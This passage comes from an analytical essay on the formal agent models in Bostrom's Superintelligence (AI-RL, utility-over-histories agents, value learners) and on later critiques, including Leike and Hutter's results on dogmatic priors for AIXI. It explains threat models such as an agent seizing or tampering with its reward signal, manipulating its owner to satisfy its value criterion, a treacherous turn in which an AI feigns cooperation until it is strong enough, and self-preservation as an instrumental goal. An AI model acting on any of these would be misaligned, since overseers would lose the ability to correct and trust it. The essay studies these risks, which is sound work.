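*y*ₖ = arg max(*y*ₖ) Σ (*r*ₖ + … + *r*ₘ) × P(*H* | *past*, *y*ₖ), summed over all histories *H*

Here *y*ₖ is the action, the *r*s are rewards, and *m* is the last step of the agent's life. *H* is a complete history from the first step to the last, and *past* is everything that happened before step *k*. The formula has most of the same parts as AIXI's:

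| Part of the formula | AIXI | AI-RL |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent does now | Takes the action with the highest expected total | The same |
| What goes into the total | All rewards from now until step *m* | The same |
| The probability of each future | Comes from the universal prior | Comes from a function P that Bostrom left open |
| The agent's own later actions | Takes the best one at every step | Predicts them using P |

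The most important feature of AI-RL is that it leaves P unspecified. It omits the universal prior, Hutter's main step, so it is "optimal" only relative to whatever P the designer supplies. An agent that is wrongly certain that one of two levers never gives a reward will pull the other forever while following the formula exactly.

To turn AI-RL into AIXI, a designer would use the universal prior for the environment's responses and have P predict that the agent will take the best action at every later step. Other predictions are possible. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) describes Self-AIXI, an agent that predicts its own future behaviour instead of searching through every sequence of actions. Under suitable assumptions, it eventually does as well as AIXI, provided it explores enough.

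Bostrom rejected AI-RL for Dewey's reason, that a capable agent would seize its reward signal. Even while people control the signal, the agent has a reason to take that control from them, so Bostrom called our relationship with it "fundamentally antagonistic" (p. 194). The argument depends on P giving some weight to the possibility of seizing the signal, as the universal prior automatically does. A narrower P might give it none.

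Moving the reward inside the machine does not help. In some systems, one module chooses actions and a second module, the critic, measures how far they fall short of a standard. The first module can minimize the measured shortfall by doing better work, but also by altering or removing the critic, which is another physical process in a computer. Bostrom did not rule out reinforcement learning as one component of a safe AI, but he thought something other than reward would have to supply its final goal, and programmers would first need to solve the value-loading problem another way (p. 189).

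### Utility over histories

The second agent is an observation-utility maximizer, or AI-OUM. It has a utility function in place of the sum of rewards:

*y*ₖ = arg max(*y*ₖ) Σ *U*(*H*) × P(*H* | *past*, *y*ₖ), summed over all histories *H*

*U* can depend on the entire history, including the agent's own actions. The designer of a cleaning robot could therefore give a low utility to every history in which the robot tapes over its dirt sensor and then reads zero. Bostrom wrote that a utility function of this kind could in principle avoid wireheading, but that specifying a suitable *U* over all possible histories looked "forbiddingly difficult" (p. 195).

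The form of the equation does not by itself make an agent safe, because it covers every agent, including reward maximizers, as Dewey observed in *Learning What to Value*. For any agent, we can set *U* to 1 for histories in which every action is the one that agent would take, and to 0 for all others. An AI-OUM with this *U* behaves exactly like the original agent, whether that agent is helpful, destructive or incompetent.

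Utility functions over histories also can't distinguish some mistakes from successes. If a clean house and a perfect illusion of one would produce the same actions and observations from beginning to end, any such function must assign them the same utility.

Anyone who combines AI-OUM with AIXI's prior must also decide what an unfinished history is worth, since some programs in the universal prior stop producing output partway through. One interpretation is that the agent dies at that point. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) gives an example with a safe action, which gives a reward of 1, and a risky one, which gives a reward of 2 but has an even chance of ending the interaction. Each step's reward counts half as much as the one before, so always playing safe is worth 1 and always taking the risk is worth 2/3.

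That calculation counts everything after death as zero, which is natural for a sum of rewards. A general utility function has no such default, because an agent that wants a house to stay clean might not mind being switched off afterwards. Wyeth and Hutter also considered treating the agent as completely ignorant of the missing part of the history. They proved that an optimal policy exists for a broad class of utility functions, roughly those in which events far enough in the future make little difference. Their work came eleven years after Bostrom's book, and they believed it was the first rigorous treatment of general utility functions for AIXI.

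Bostrom suggested that it may be more natural to assign utility to possible worlds, which gives the perfect Bayesian agent of Box 1 again. A world with a clean house differs from one with only the illusion of a clean house, so *U* can assign them different values. The original problem remains, however, because the programmer still has to write *U*.

### The value learner

The third agent, AI-VL, is Bostrom's adaptation of Dewey's value learner. In Dewey's version, the evidence about utility functions comes from the agent's history and not from the state of the world. Bostrom's formula is

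*y* = arg max(*y*) Σ(*w*) P(*w* | *E*, *y*) × Σ(*U*) *U*(*w*) × P(V(*U*) | *w*)

Here *w* is a possible world, *E* is the agent's total evidence, and V is the value criterion, the designers' standard for what makes a utility function the right one. V(*U*) is the claim that *U* meets this standard, for example that *U* describes the preferences of a particular person. For each action, the agent estimates how probable each world would be. It averages the values that the candidate utility functions assign to each world, weighted by how likely each function is to be right there, and then averages the results over all worlds, weighted by their probabilities.

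Suppose a household robot finds boxes of old papers in the attic. It assigns a 70% probability to the owner wanting them gone and a 30% probability to the owner treasuring them. Each possibility has its own utility function.

| Action | Utility if the owner wants them gone (0.7) | Utility if the owner treasures them (0.3) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throw the boxes out now | 10 | −100 | −23 |
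| Ask, then do what the owner wants | 8 | 8 | 8 |

The robot asks, although the owner probably wants the boxes gone. As with the two levers in the first section, the information is worth more than what is given up to get it, which here is two points for the delay. *value learners and wireheading*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes a similar point with a drone that delivers sandwiches. To behave sensibly, the drone has to judge each action by the utility function it will have after the action.

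Bostrom gives the example of an agent whose goal is to realize the values described in a sealed envelope (p. 192). The agent can guess at these values from other things people have written, and it has a strong reason to learn more, since almost any value is easier to promote once it is known. If it thinks the values are likely enough to concern human welfare, it will also avoid drastic steps it could not undo.

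This caution lasts only as long as the uncertainty. The robot in the attic will throw the boxes out without asking once it is more than about 98% sure that the owner wants them gone. That may be reasonable if its confidence is well founded, but if the right utility function is missing from its list, the robot can become just as sure of a wrong one.

The calculation also assumes that the two utility functions share a scale. For an agent with only one utility function, dividing every number in it by 100 doesn't change the agent's choices. But if the programmers divide only the second function by 100, throwing the boxes out is worth 6.7 and asking about 5.6, so the robot throws them out instead of asking. Bostrom acknowledged in note 17 that comparing and averaging utility functions is a problem in general.

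A badly chosen criterion can even give the agent a reason to change the answer. Suppose the right utility function is defined as whatever the owner will want tomorrow, and the robot can easily talk the owner into wanting the boxes gone. Persuading the owner and then throwing the boxes out is worth 10, while asking honestly is worth 8. Bostrom described the same danger in his envelope example, where an agent whose goal refers to the letter without specifying a time could replace the letter with one that is easier to satisfy. To specify a time, the programmers have to define time, and an agent that defines it by the hands of a clock may try to change the time by moving them (pp. 193–196).

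According to the LessWrong post, value learning does not permit wireheading in the traditional sense, because updating the utility function is an abstract process, not a physical one. This is true of an agent that only wants to tamper with its own memory, since the designers' rule fixes in advance what counts as evidence. But fixing the rule doesn't help if it counts an owner's statements as evidence even when the agent has manipulated the owner. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, worked out the conditions under which some types of agent have this problem and gave an example of an "indifferent" agent that avoids it.

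### What note 19 leaves open

Bostrom called the procedure "wildly computationally intractable" (p. 196), for the same reason as the agent in Box 1. In note 19 (pp. 292–293), he explained how much the formula assumes, even as an ideal.

The first gap is the list of possible actions. These could be basic motor commands, such as sending a pulse to a wheel, or larger units, such as cleaning the kitchen. Writing to memory can also have important consequences, so it ought to count as an action. But evaluating a single action takes many memory writes, and if the agent had to evaluate each of those first, it would never get started. Some cruder process therefore has to pick out a few actions worth evaluating, and the formula does not supply one.

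If the list of possible worlds is too short, the AI may be unable to represent its actual situation and will then make bad decisions. A list based on nineteenth-century physics would probably have left out curved spacetime, and Bostrom thought our own list might have gaps just as large. If the list is too long, assigning probabilities to its members becomes technically difficult. Bostrom thought the ideal might be an AI that could extend the list itself, by the principles people would use.

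Bostrom did not consider the probabilities of those worlds strictly part of the value-loading problem, because an AI that predicts badly would not be dangerous in the way he had in mind. But he saw a risk that an AI could predict well enough to be effective and still be wrong about something of great moral importance. For example, it could design excellent factories but be wrong about which beings are conscious.

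AIXI's definition settles most of these questions but makes the agent uncomputable, and the agent's goal is still whatever reward it happens to receive. AI-VL is more specific about how an agent could be uncertain about its goal, but it leaves almost everything else unspecified.

### The missing criterion

Above all, the formulas separate the value criterion, V, from the rest of the problem. If programmers could express V in a form that an AI can use, the AI could use its general intelligence to find out which utility function satisfies it. But the formulas do not help anyone write V. Bostrom described value learning as a research programme rather than an available technique, although he thought it might be the best solution if it worked (p. 201). In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares discussed methods for building such systems and the open problems in having them learn values from labelled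 examples.

Bostrom expected a superintelligence to understand what people mean without trouble, but thought it would be difficult to make it care (p. 196). An AI could know exactly what the letter's writer meant and still pursue another interpretation of the words. Ideally, programmers would install the right motivation before the AI could fully represent human concepts, and that motivation would have to survive every later change in how the AI understands the world.

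Box 12 describes two attempts, which Bostrom called half-baked, to define V by a trick. One, by Paul Christiano, uses Kolmogorov complexity. Researchers would record gigabytes of data about how one person responds to various inputs. The simplest mathematical model that fits all the data might accurately emulate that person's brain. V would then pick out the utility function that the emulated person would choose after working with a computer of unlimited capacity.

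Nobody could find the simplest model, but Christiano's proposal needs only a definition of it. The AI would not have to find it either, because it could reason about what the person would probably choose, much as the agent with the envelope guesses at the letter. The proposal's weak point is its assumption that the simplest model matches the person. A program could reproduce every recorded response yet behave quite differently from the person in an unrecorded situation, such as being asked to choose a utility function for a superintelligence.

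## Which of the book's arguments need a near-optimal agent, and what critics said

The formulas in Chapter 12 describe agents that nobody can build. Chapters 7 and 8 warn about machines that people might build, and those warnings would lose most of their force if they applied only to perfect reasoners. Bostrom thought that existing algorithms, such as AIXItl, could probably produce a superintelligence if they had enough computing power, but that even another hundred years of Moore's law, the long-running growth in the power of computer chips, would not provide enough (p. 286). A superintelligence that people build will need better methods, and it will fall short of the ideal in ways that are hard to foresee.

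### Orthogonality

In the equations for ideal agents, the goal is a separate term. A designer can change it without changing how the agent reasons, so the orthogonality thesis is trivially true for these agents.

This does not show which goals real machines will have. Armstrong did not try to show that intelligence and goals vary freely as a system develops. He expected a particular team with a narrow range of goals in mind to build the first AIs. For that team, he wrote, the thesis is mainly a warning that high intelligence does not guarantee good goals.

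Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who works on the open-source project OpenCog, thought that even this gave the thesis too much importance. In *Superintelligence: Fears, Promises and Potentials* (2015), he objected to the words "in principle" in Bostrom's statement of it. He argued that thermodynamics also allows your head, in principle, to reassemble itself into a three-headed robotic chicken, and nobody worries about that. He added that nobody will pick an AI at random from all possible minds. People will design it and teach it, and it will keep developing through contact with them and the physical world.

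This is a good objection to inferring danger from orthogonality alone. But Bostrom also gave an argument that does not assume an ideal agent. A programmer in a hurry to get an AI working would tend to choose a simple and meaningless goal, because human values are much harder to code than a goal like calculating the digits of pi (p. 107).

That argument assumes that a programmer writes the goal. Developers who train a neural network don't write its goal, so the difficulty of coding a goal matters less than what the network learns from its training. It might learn roughly what they intended, or something else that led to the same behaviour during training. Goertzel is right that training doesn't pick goals at random, but it can still produce one the developers didn't intend. By 2025 this had become Yudkowsky's main argument too. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Nate Soares argue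 mostly from how developers train AI systems, and very little from ideal agents.

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis does not require an optimal agent, or one whose goal is stored separately from the rest of the machine. In note 3 to Chapter 7 (p. 279), he wrote that the thesis could hold even for an "optimization process" so alien that nothing in it clearly corresponds to beliefs or desires. In note 5, he added that an agent could be superintelligent without being fully rational about means and ends in every domain. But the equations support the thesis less when a machine is less like the agents they describe. If a single network produces both a machine's predictions and its choices, changing its goal may also change what it is good at.

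In *Existential Risk from AI and Orthogonality* (2021), the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argued that the case for AI risk uses "intelligence" in two senses. The claim that machines will surpass us is about general intelligence, which in humans includes the ability to think about one's own goals. The orthogonality thesis is only about skill at finding means to a given end. A machine with general intelligence could question whether a goal such as making paperclips is worth pursuing. It is unclear why a machine with only the narrower skill would outdo us at everything.

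The best reply is that a machine may be able to think about its goal without being inclined to give it up. One example is Bostrom's superintelligence that understands what people mean but doesn't care. It might pretend to care until it was too strong to stop (p. 121). AIXI is another clear example. It could learn to predict a philosopher's arguments against its goal, because they would be among its observations, but its formula has no step at which an argument changes what it maximizes. Müller and Cannon could answer that a trained machine may not have such a rigid structure. AIXI shows that an ideal agent can reason about morality without being motivated by it, but not how often this will happen in practice.

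### Instrumental convergence

Instrumental convergence requires an agent that plans towards some outcome, but the planning can be mediocre. A delivery robot that looks only a few steps ahead still has a reason to charge its battery before a long trip. Bostrom thought that more intelligent agents would be more likely to recognize such reasons (p. 109), so the argument gets stronger with ability and does not suddenly start to work at the optimum. He also gave exceptions to each of his five examples:

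| Instrumental goal | Why it usually helps | An exception in the book |
|---|---|---|
| Staying in existence | The agent can keep working on its goal | It expects its makers to build a successor with a similar goal (p. 119) |
| Keeping the same final goal | Its future self will pursue that goal | Others will trade with it only if it really values keeping its promises (p. 110) |
| Becoming more intelligent | It makes better decisions | It already has reliable expert advice (p. 111) |
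| Better technology | It gets more from the same inputs | Developing and learning to use the technology costs too much (p. 112) |
| More resources | It can do more of almost anything | It lacks the technology to acquire or use them cheaply (p. 114) |

The case for acquiring information is weaker than formal theory suggests. Free information never has negative value for an ideal agent, because the agent can ignore it. Bostrom pointed out in note 13 (p. 280) that this assumes, among other things, that other agents can't see what the agent knows. If a robot is negotiating to buy a house and the seller can read its memory, the robot will do better if it doesn't know the highest price its owner would pay.

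Goertzel complained that Bostrom's thesis, that a "wide range" of goals lead to the same means, is too vague to dispute. The range could be 90% of goals or 0.01%, and he thought nobody knew enough to give even a rough number. His complaint is fair, though the proportion that matters for safety is the one among machines that people are likely to build, and the thesis includes no estimate of it.

Goertzel also argued that competition might favour machines that don't try to preserve themselves. Suppose one AI can build any successor it likes, while another will build only successors that continue its own identity. The first has more designs to choose from, so it should win a struggle for power. He thought an AI that insists on keeping its utility function would be at a similar disadvantage. Bostrom had already accepted part of this, writing that software which can copy itself may have little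 reason to preserve a particular body or program.

The rest of Goertzel's argument is about which machines would survive, while Bostrom's is about what a machine with a goal has reason to do. Both could be right, because an AI might have good reason to keep its goal and still lose to one that doesn't keep its goal. Goertzel did not think such a simple contest was very likely. If it did happen, it is hard to see why people would be safer with the winner, which would be the AI most willing to build powerful successors with unpredictable goals.

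### Deception and loopholes

In Chapter 8, Bostrom warned of a "treacherous turn," in which an AI cooperates while it is weak and pursues its own goal once it is strong enough. To do this, the AI must have a goal that its developers don't share, understand that they would intervene if they knew, and plan for a time when they no longer could. This doesn't require a near-optimal agent, since human embezzlers do something similar.

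Bostrom even described a weakness that only an imperfect agent would have. The AI must at some moment first realize that it should hide its intentions, and at that moment it has not yet hidden anything (p. 282). AIXI would have no such moment, because it considers every possible plan from the start. Goertzel saw no reason to expect treacherous turns to be especially likely, and suggested experiments to find out when weaker AIs behave this way. His proposal is sensible because the argument does not apply only to near-perfect agents.

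Bostrom's warning about loopholes, which he called perverse instantiation, also does not require a near-optimal agent. In his example, an AI with the goal of making us smile paralyses our faces into permanent smiles (p. 120). The AI only needs to find a plan that scores higher than the one its designers had in mind, not the best possible plan. Bostrom also warned that a superintelligence might find a loophole where we had looked hard and found none. To do that, it would have to search better than its designers, but its search could still be very far from optimal.

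Goertzel replied that such examples show that simple ways of specifying goals fail, and that an AI could instead absorb human values by interacting with people, though he accepted that it might still learn the wrong lessons. His criticism applies well to goals written as a short phrase, but less well to a system that learns from people's approval, because tricking people can also be an easier way to get approval.

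One lesser-known argument depends more directly on Solomonoff's theory. Bostrom considered making an AI safer by denying it information about the world, but he doubted that this would work, because a superintelligence might use a prior that favours simpler worlds to deduce a lot from its own code and circuits. In a note, he suggests that this prior could be a computable approximation of the Solomonoff prior (p. 284).

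The theory gives limited support here. Solomonoff's guarantee bounds the total error over a long sequence of observations. Predictions made before those observations arrive depend heavily on the reference machine, and the guarantee does not ensure that they are accurate. The AI could still learn something from its hardware, but how much depends on the hardware and cannot be determined from the universal prior.

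### The endless paperclip count

Bostrom made a stronger claim about resources, arguing that a superintelligence without rivals would often keep acquiring them indefinitely, even if its goal concerned only a small region of space (pp. 113–114). It could use the extra resources to build better defences, or computers that work out how to use its other resources more efficiently. Once it could build space probes that copy themselves, each further acquisition would use very few resources.

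If the AI cares less about the distant future, that would not stop it from expanding. Bostrom explained in note 19 (p. 281) that discounting reduces the present value of both the cost and the benefit of launching a probe in 100 million years by the same factor. The AI will therefore keep expanding as long as the benefit is larger than the cost, however small both are.

Bostrom's paperclip examples show how much this depends on the goal. If the goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, the millionth adds as much utility as the first, so any capable planner has a reason to want more metal. But he argued that an AI with the goal of making exactly one million paperclips could also keep working forever. It would stop making paperclips but would count them, inspect them and build more computers to check for mistakes, because a sensible Bayesian agent never becomes completely certain that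 it has succeeded (pp. 123–124).

For illustration, suppose that success has utility 1 and failure 0, and that the AI has already counted its paperclips but there is still a one-in-a-billion chance that the number is wrong. Counting again and correcting any error it finds will halve that chance, which raises expected utility by one part in two billion. If counting has no downside, the AI counts again. The next count adds one part in four billion, and the one after that adds one part in eight billion. The gain never reaches zero, so the AI never stops, although all future counts together can add no more than a billionth to its expected utility.

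Now suppose that each count costs one hundred-millionth of the value of success. This is 20 times as much as the AI could gain from the next count, so it stops at once. The cost would make no difference while the AI still had serious doubts:

| Chance that the number is wrong | Gain from another count | Count again if it is free? | Count again at a cost of 1 in 100 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 200 | Yes | Yes |
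| 1 in a million | 1 in 2 million | Yes | Yes |
| 1 in 50 million | 1 in 100 million | Yes | Makes no difference |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 2 billion | Yes | No |

An AI that started with a 1% doubt would count 19 more times and then stop. A penalty in the utility function also rules out larger projects. When the doubt is one in a billion, no plan can raise expected utility by more than a billionth, so converting a planet into computers would lower it if the utility function subtracts even slightly more than that for doing so.

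But designers have to build in a penalty for continuing. The only goal of Bostrom's AI is its million paperclips, so by that standard it has nothing to lose by continuing. He made an exception for an AI with a special kind of motivation system, or with a goal that penalizes plans whose effects are too wide-ranging (p. 123). A penalty stops the calculation above, but designers could easily get it wrong. If they penalize only counting, the AI can build a better camera instead.

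This argument depends on the ideal more than any other in Chapters 7 and 8. The AI must never become certain, must notice every difference in expected utility and must act on it, however small. An ordinary computer may fail to notice some differences. If it stores the probability of success in the usual 64-bit format, it will round the number to exactly 1 by the 25th count, and further counting will appear pointless. If it stores the probability of failure instead, it can go on for over a thousand counts, because the format is much more precise near zero. A self-improving AI might have repaired its arithmetic long before then, but whether a real machine stops could still depend on details that the ideal leaves out.

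Bostrom considered whether designers could avoid the problem with a satisficing agent, one that seeks a good enough outcome (pp. 124–125). They could change the goal so that any number of paperclips from 999,000 to 1,001,000 is equally good. He argued that the AI still couldn't be certain it was within the range and would keep checking. This argument has the same weakness as the original one, since the AI would stop if checking carried a small penalty.

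Designers could instead change how the AI chooses, by having it accept the first plan it finds that has at least a 95% chance of success. Bostrom's objection, which does not depend on tiny probabilities, is that the first plan the AI thinks of might be to do whatever makes success most likely, and that plan would pass the test. The rule accepts both a single factory and a galaxy full of computers. How often this would go wrong depends on the order in which the AI considers plans, and an AI that looked first at plans that use few resources would probably settle for the factory. Bostrom claimed that people find it much easier to convince themselves that they have a solution than to find one, not that no solution exists.

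### Do capable machines have to be maximizers?

All these arguments start with a machine that pursues a goal. Some writers have tried to show that any sufficiently advanced machine will pursue one, because otherwise it would waste opportunities. Suppose a robot prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea, and will pay a penny each time to exchange a drink for one it prefers. After three exchanges it has its original drink back and is three pennies poorer. The post *There are no coherence theorems* summarizes and rejects the general argument. According to that argument, agents that can't be represented as maximizing expected utility are liable to choose one strategy when another would never be worse and would sometimes be better. Advanced AIs will not make such mistakes, the argument goes, so they will be representable as expected utility maximizers, which are likely to be dangerous.

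Rohin Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, disputed the last step. As Dewey had observed, any behaviour maximizes some utility function, even that of a robot that lies on the floor and twitches. If the robot values only the twitches, it never loses anything it values, and it is harmless. In a later comment, *Exactly which objection are you talking about here?*, Shah made the narrower claim that coherence arguments do not imply AI risk without further assumptions about the world or about which utility functions are likely.

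Shah is right, and the point also applies to the agent in Box 1. If its utility function can be anything, any behaviour is consistent with the formula. The danger in Bostrom's examples comes from the particular functions he chose, which are about things in the world such as paperclips.

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, accepted Shah's logic but thought it missed what matters in practice, because an argument can make some kinds of behaviour more likely without ruling out the rest. In one of her examples, an assistant program buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It then switches to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and finally accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week for less than the $5 membership offered.

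If the program was trying to get its user a good membership and save money, it has failed by its own standards and has a reason to change, though an observer could say instead that it just likes accepting offers. Its makers have a similar reason to change it, and programs that waste less may do better in competition. Grace expected that such changes would usually make a system pursue ordinary goals more effectively, and would rarely turn it into something like the twitching robot. She did not know how strong this pressure towards consistency was. Humans are still inconsistent after hundreds of thousands of years of it, and it may not affect a system without anything like preferences.

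"There are no coherence theorems" denies an earlier step, the claim that agents who are not maximizers must be open to exploitation. An agent may have no preference between two options without regarding them as equally good, just as a person may be unable to rank a career in music against one in law. Such an agent can't be represented as maximizing a single utility function, but it can avoid being exploited by never accepting anything worse than an option it has already turned down.

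Bostrom's book depends little on how this dispute is resolved. He wrote that an agent has no strong general reason to remove every inconsistency from its beliefs just because a clever bookmaker could exploit them, since it may never meet such a bookmaker (p. 111). He could also simply assume that people will build machines that pursue goals, because such machines would be useful.

Eric Drexler questioned that assumption in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He expected AI to develop as a growing collection of services, each performing a limited task, such as translating a text or designing a component. Some would help develop better services. Together they could eventually do anything a superintelligent agent could, although none would need long-term goals. If Drexler is right, an ideal agent is a poor model of advanced AI, because it puts all the intelligence into a single system with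 a single purpose.

An obvious objection is that somebody could assemble the services into an agent. Bostrom made a similar point about an AI that only answers yes or no. A user could ask it whether the first symbol in the code of a more powerful AI is a zero, then ask about the second symbol, and so on until the whole program was written (p. 285). Drexler gave a good reason to think that people could get most of the benefits without building such agents, though he did not claim that building them was impossible. Whether people will be content with most of the benefits depends more on economics and politics than on the theory of intelligence.

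Weinbaum and Veitas (2015), in *Open Ended Intelligence*, rejected the model of an agent that pursues given goals in a given environment. They objected that the Legg–Hutter definition and AIXI start with an agent that already has a boundary and a goal, so the problem has already been defined. They thought the earlier process that defines the problem was also a form of intelligence, and that no "universal goal" covering all others could replace it, because whatever serves some goals will damage others. They wanted to study how agents and goals form, as in the evolution of life or the development of a brain.

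These critics are right that AIXI doesn't explain where goals come from. But they went too far in claiming that the definition excludes environments with other intelligent agents, whose responses can't be known in advance. An environment can include an opponent that learns and still be computable, as long as a program could reproduce the opponent's behaviour.

In a message that Goertzel quoted, Weinbaum argued that the orthogonality thesis in Bostrom's book is deeply flawed because competence and goals develop together, determine each other and can't seriously be separated. This does not refute Armstrong's claim about which agents can exist, though it may be a good description of how children grow up. Adults whose skills and goals grew together still want very different things.

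Goertzel found the open-ended view attractive, though in 1993 he had defined intelligence as the ability to achieve complex goals in complex environments, and he still found that definition useful for building AI. He expected superintelligent machines to outgrow the goals people gave them, so he thought a paperclip maximizer very unlikely. But such a machine could also outgrow a good goal. Bostrom's argument that an agent will protect its final goal is alarming if the goal is to make paperclips, but it is also a reason to hope that a good goal would last.

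## What was proved and disputed about AIXI after the book, 2015–2026

Bostrom's critics mostly argued about goals, and few asked whether AIXI, the model for much of this reasoning, is the best possible agent. Hutter and his doctoral student Jan Leike examined that question in 2015, a year after *Superintelligence* appeared, and their answer undermined most of Hutter's original optimality claims.

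### Priors that ruin AIXI

AIXI's starting probabilities depend on the reference machine, as those of Solomonoff's predictor do. A poor choice of machine does limited harm to prediction. Suppose every program is seven bits longer on one machine than on another. Using the first machine then adds at most seven to the number of times the predictor can give the true next bit of a deterministic sequence a probability of one half or less.

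Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that AIXI has no comparable protection. Their construction starts with any computable policy, however foolish, such as always pulling the left lever. They then define an environment that behaves as the ordinary universal prior predicts while the agent follows this policy, but sends the agent to Hutter's rewardless "hell" as soon as it deviates. Finally, they choose a reference machine on which this environment has a very short program. Every other environment keeps some weight, so the prior is still universal.

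On one such machine, the threatening environment has about 99% of the total weight, and all other environments share the remaining 1%. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the left lever gives 0.05 per pull while the right lever would really give 1. AIXI assigns 99% probability to the right lever leading to hell, so even if the other 1% of cases go perfectly, its expected reward for pulling right is less than 0.01 per step. AIXI therefore always pulls left.

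Experience doesn't help, because the threatening environment and the ordinary prior make the same predictions as long as the agent keeps pulling left. AIXI could distinguish them only by pulling the right lever, which it never does. It will give up the policy only if the expected reward from pulling left falls to about 0.01 or less, when it has almost nothing to lose. Leike and Hutter called this a dogmatic prior, because fear of hell makes the agent conform to an arbitrary ideology.

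A dogmatic prior can do severe damage even on easy tasks. In a game that rewards an agent for each bit it predicts correctly, such a prior can make AIXI follow a policy that gets only every third bit right, which is worse than tossing a coin. An agent that cares only about its next reward is immune because threats about the future don't affect it, but it also never gives up reward now to get more later.

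A surprisingly small bias can spoil the prior. On the machine with the 99% threat, an ordinary program needs only 7 extra bits. A bias of that size makes Solomonoff's predictor give only a handful of bad forecasts, but it can make AIXI lose nearly all of its reward. This is because a predictor observes the next bit whatever it forecast, while an agent observes only the results of the actions it takes.

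Leike and Hutter also found a machine on which AIXI is indifferent between all its possible actions. It works for an agent with two possible actions and a fixed lifetime, for example 100 steps. Every program on this machine begins with 100 extra bits, one for each step. If a step's bit is 1, the machine swaps the agent's two actions before the environment receives them. All patterns of swaps have equal weight, so whichever action the agent takes, the environment is equally likely to receive either one. Every policy then has the same expected reward, and AIXI's behaviour depends on how the designer breaks ties. The machine is artificial, with no programs of 100 bits or fewer, and the construction fails if the agent lives longer than 100 steps.

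### What was left of the optimality claims

Hutter had proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter proved that every policy is Pareto optimal, including one that does nothing.

Suppose some rival is at least as good as an idle agent in every environment and better in one. At some point the rival must act while the idle agent does not. Some computable environment replays the history up to that point, then gives full reward forever to an agent that does nothing at the next step and no reward to any other. The rival does worse there, which contradicts the assumption. The same construction works for any policy against any rival, so Hutter's theorem is true but does not distinguish AIXI from an idle agent.

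The Legg–Hutter measure still distinguishes between agents, but the choice of reference machine can determine which agent scores higher. Suppose AIXI's first action is to pull left. Some reference machine gives 99% of the weight to an environment in which pulling left first leads to hell and any other first action leads to heaven. Under that machine's measure, AIXI scores at most 0.01, and every agent that starts differently scores at least 0.99. For any computable policy, including doing nothing, some reference machine brings its score arbitrarily close to the maximum. AIXI with a dogmatic prior for a terrible policy, meanwhile, scores close to the minimum on an ordinary reference machine.

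Even if AIXI and the measure use the same machine, another agent can get close to the top score without anything resembling thought. If later rewards count for less and less, the agent can follow a finite table of AIXI's first moves, then do anything at all, and still score almost as well as AIXI.

Leike and Hutter concluded that no remaining optimality result for AIXI was both objective and nontrivial. They called AIXI a relative theory of intelligence because it depends on the choice of universal Turing machine, but allowed that it might still serve as a gold standard. Leike repeated this conclusion in his thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*. He quoted Hutter's expectation that AIXI would prove universally optimal and wrote that the new results seriously challenged it.

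These are worst cases, and nobody is likely to choose a dogmatic machine by accident. Small changes to the reference machine had little effect on Legg and Veness's test results. But the proofs show that an agent can consider every computable environment and still behave terribly. This weakens Bostrom's suggestion that the exact prior would matter little. Two agents whose priors differ by only a few bits can disagree forever about an action that neither ever takes.

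### Better machines and bolder agents

One remedy would be to find a natural reference machine, as Markus Müller tried to do in 2010. He supposed that machines simulate one another at random, with simulations more likely when the translator is shorter, and looked for a stable long-run distribution that would show which machines are most typical. No such distribution exists. Another remedy would be to accept only machines with short translators to and from a trusted machine, but someone would have to choose the trusted machine. The limit on translator length would also have to be very strict, because the translator in one direction needed only 7 bits in the example above, and the one in the other direction is short if the foolish policy is simple.

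Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, gave up on absolute simplicity. They started from the fact that data alone never determine a prediction. Suppose a function maps each whole number from 0 to 18 to a whole number in the same range, and a learner has seen it map 4, 8 and 11 to themselves. Most people would guess that it also maps 0 to itself. But about 288 quintillion functions fit these observations, and equal numbers of them give each of the 19 possible answers for 0. Past success with similar puzzles doesn't justify the guess, because the same counting argument applies to sequences of puzzles. Any learner that does better than chance must therefore start with some bias.

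Ebtekar and colleagues proposed a bias towards whatever is easily accessible from the learner's "information vantage point", meaning everything it already knows or can look up. They measured program length on a machine with access to all of this information, so a short program can produce the full text of *Hamlet* if the learner has memorized the play. This guarantees that another predictor can beat Solomonoff's only to the extent that that predictor's code contains extra information about the data.

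This is a sensible way to choose a machine, and it explains why a specialist can beat a general learner that starts from nothing. But the guarantee covers prediction, where the learner's actions don't affect the data, so it doesn't show that AIXI with the same prior would explore enough.

The other remedy is to change the agent. AIXI gives near rewards more weight than distant ones, so it has to seek reward before it has learned much, when it still relies on its prior. BayesExp, an agent from Tor Lattimore's 2013 thesis, adds periods of pure exploration whenever it expects to learn enough from them. Leike studied Thompson sampling, an older method in which the agent picks an environment at random according to its current beliefs, acts for a while as if that environment were the real one, and then picks again. Under suitable conditions on how it weights the future, BayesExp's average shortfall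 from the best possible performance tends to zero in every computable environment, whatever the reference machine. Thompson sampling has a similar guarantee.

This property, called asymptotic optimality, is the only one that Leike found to be objective, attainable and nontrivial. It is also dangerous to aim for. "Best possible" means the best that is still possible from the agent's current situation, so an agent in a trap with no way out satisfies the definition, because all its remaining actions are equally bad. And an agent that must eventually do well in every environment has to explore every possible trap in case it leads to a high reward. Leike, using a formulation suggested by the philosopher Toby Ord, wrote that an agent either gets caught in a trap or is not asymptotically optimal.

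The objection disappears when every mistake is recoverable, and the average loss per step of an agent like Leike's then keeps shrinking. But Bostrom was concerned with mistakes that nobody can undo. For a machine that gets only one try, AIXI may be too timid or too reckless, depending on its prior, and agents with the objective guarantee are reckless by design.

### Sterkenburg's case against universality

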